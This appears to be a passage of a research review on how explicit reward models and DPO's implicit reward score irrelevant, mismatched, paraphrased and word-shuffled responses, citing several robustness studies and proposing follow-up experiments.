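Razin and colleagues prove that if every training response is a single token and the representations are fixed, training never changes the difference in implicit reward between two tokens that do not appear in the data. This is because the terms that depend on the unseen tokens cancel. Under these conditions, a model trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" would learn nothing about whether "Sure" is a better answer than "purple". An explicit reward model could learn this if the representations already separate the two. Representations also change in real training, as they could in the experiments, so the proof does not mean that DPO can never teach relevance.

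One other explanation they tested is that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained Pythia 1B on a puzzle in which the goal is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but never produced a valid route.

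Two other differences between explicit and implicit reward models did not explain the gap either. An explicit reward normally uses only the representation at the end of the response, whereas the implicit reward adds up contributions from every token. Explicit models still had an advantage when they were trained on the representations at all positions. The implicit reward also uses a reference model, but removing it did not eliminate the gap.

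None of these experiments included off-topic or scrambled text. The theory suggests that a change in implicit reward can depend heavily on which words a response uses. But the words alone cannot explain why the shuffled chosen response's score fell during SFT, because it has the same words as the response the model was trained on. The context of each word must also matter, as it does in the formula.

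### Scoring a response after the wrong prompt

Explicit reward models clearly penalize irrelevance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took responses to 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, and scored each one after its own prompt, after four random others, and after three related prompts that asked for something else. The response never changed, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt.

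The table shows how often a response scored higher after its own prompt than after any of the four random prompts, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. The drops are in standard deviations of the original scores.

| Reward model | Own prompt highest | Drop after random prompts | Drop after related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 3.60 | 2.55 |
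| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 99% | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 3.25 | 2.16 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 94% | 3.37 | 1.77 |

A control experiment replaced every response with the same polite sentence, which would suit any question. The original prompts then scored higher than the random ones only 19–21% of the time, so the models were responding to the match between prompt and response rather than simply giving higher scores to certain prompts.

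Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own reward models from Qwen3 1.7B on 6,667 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair were to the same prompt, so the models never had to compare a relevant answer with one to a different question. With the Bradley–Terry loss, which DPO also uses, an answer's score still dropped by about 2.0 standard deviations when it was placed after a random prompt. Training on the answers' ratings instead gave a drop of about 2.8. Ordinary preference data can therefore be enough for an explicit reward model to learn to penalize irrelevance. Pretraining probably helped, because it had already taught the underlying language model which texts tend to follow which.

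The penalty also depends on formatting. Removing the end-of-response marker reduced the penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main reward models that use such a marker. A reward model may therefore distinguish relevant from irrelevant answers very well in its usual format but much less well in a slightly different one.

The same test would work for the implicit reward, with x as a response's own prompt and x′ as another:

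implicit reward(x, y) − implicit reward(x′, y)

If this difference is positive on average for unseen responses, DPO has strengthened the model's preference for responses that fit the prompt. The absolute scores cannot show this, because the reference model can already give a response a higher probability after its own prompt than after another. Ren and Sutherland scored irrelevant answers after the wrong prompts but did not publish this comparison for the same unseen texts.

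Reward models also respond to much subtler mismatches. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and rescored responses whose wording suited both versions. The first Skywork model in the table scored each response slightly higher after its original prompt, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. It was apparently responding to small differences in how each response was tailored to its prompt.

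The same Skywork model is less reliable at recognizing which of several relevant answers best fits a request than at recognizing that an answer belongs to another question. *RMGAP* (2026) describes a benchmark with four responses in different styles and a separate prompt written to suit each one. For example, a formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty explanation goes with a prompt about a workshop for teenagers. The model averaged about 70% on this benchmark.

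The main evidence that the prompt has little effect on reward models' scores comes from mathematics. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. Removing the question changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution. When the reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, removing the question lowered average accuracy across four tests only from 66.5% to 66.1%.

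But a solution usually repeats enough of the problem for a reader to guess the question. Xu and colleagues found that swapping the questions between solutions changed the scores more than removing the questions did, and that randomly changing the numbers in the question had the largest effect. The models therefore used the question when it was there. These results are weak evidence about chat assistants, because they show how much the scores changed but not whether they rose or fell, and because the models were trained on correct and incorrect solutions rather than on human preferences.

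*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a training method that deals with irrelevance directly. It attaches two answers to an unrelated question and trains the reward model to treat them as equally good. This discourages the model from favoring an answer for its length or format when neither is relevant. It does not teach the model that both answers are bad, because their scores could both be high as long as they are equal. The full method, which also trains on deliberately improved and worsened answers, raised average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by up to 5.4%.

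### Damaged and shuffled responses

There is less evidence on well-formed text. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of edits to prompts and responses, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. Most edits affected both responses in a pair equally, so the better one should still have scored higher. All ten reward models they tested became less accurate, in some cases worse than guessing.

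In the mathematics problems, the correct solution always gave its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered the reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case, so the model had relied partly on the format to identify the correct solution.

These results show that a response's form can affect how a reward model ranks its content, which is different from preferring good form. If a model lowered the reward of every response with typing errors by the same amount, its rankings would not change, and Wu and colleagues would have counted it as robust. They did not test whether a response loses reward when its words are out of order. Their closest edit was to delete one random word from each text.

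They also trained a reward model with an extra penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On ordinary conversations, the edits lowered this model's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 15.3 without the penalty, even though most of the edits were not paraphrases. However, its accuracy on the unedited conversations was 90.5%, compared with 93.6% without the penalty. Much of reward models' sensitivity to wording therefore comes from how people train them.

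Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, tested shuffled replies while looking for an automatic way to reward humor. The idea was that a witty reply should be surprising but still make sense. A language model predicted an ordinary continuation of the conversation and one with a twist, and a separate network converted both predictions and the actual reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A reply passed if it was far enough from the ordinary continuation and closer to the one with the twist.

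The filter passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words shuffled. It had not learned from human preferences, so its failure is not evidence about models that have. The result does show that a measure of meaning can fail to distinguish witty replies from scrambled ones.

Larson then scored the same replies by their log-likelihood under a chat model, which separated the real replies from the shuffled ones perfectly. Ren and Sutherland's probe used the same kind of measurement. Larson's result confirms that language models are very sensitive to word order, but any well-trained language model should be, with or without preference finetuning. A later version that combined both tests blocked the shuffled replies but also rejected some witty ones. A low score can mean that a text is broken or just unexpected.

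Researchers could test whether preference training adds anything by having explicit reward models score unseen responses and shuffled versions of them, then comparing the scores with those of the underlying language model. They should include lightly shuffled responses that are still understandable, because a lower score on those would reflect their form rather than lost content.

### Reading text that the model would never write

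A model may give scrambled text a low score and still be able to understand it. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues gave GPT-4 sentences in which the letters of every word were in random order. In restoring them, GPT-4 removed about 95% of the differences from the originals. When it answered questions about a scrambled passage, it kept 87.8% of the benefit that the readable passage provided. The words stayed in order, however, so sentence structure may have helped.

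Restoring the order of larger units has proved harder. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) used 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They chose these because each has only one correct order, whereas a scrambled sentence can often be put back together in several acceptable ways. Between October 2025 and January 2026, they gave twelve models every possible wrong order of each expression.

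Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions. Picking one of the other 23 orders at random would succeed about 4% of the time. Reasoning helped most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 20% to 62%. Kang and colleagues also found that models often explained an expression correctly but failed to restore its order. So a model that cannot put a text back in order may still be able to identify what it is about.

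In both studies, the scrambled text was part of the prompt, which tests whether a model can read it. Ren and Sutherland instead score scrambled text as a response, which measures how likely the model is to write it. Similarly, the model in the route puzzle could recognize valid routes that it never produced. DPO could therefore make a scrambled answer far less probable without affecting the model's ability to understand one.

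Researchers could test this by putting scrambled passages in the prompt and asking the model the same questions about them before and after DPO. They could also show it a normal reply and its shuffled version and ask which is better. If the model's answers on both tasks stayed the same while the shuffled reply's score fell by 200 points, DPO would have made the model less likely to write such text without changing how well it reads or judges it.
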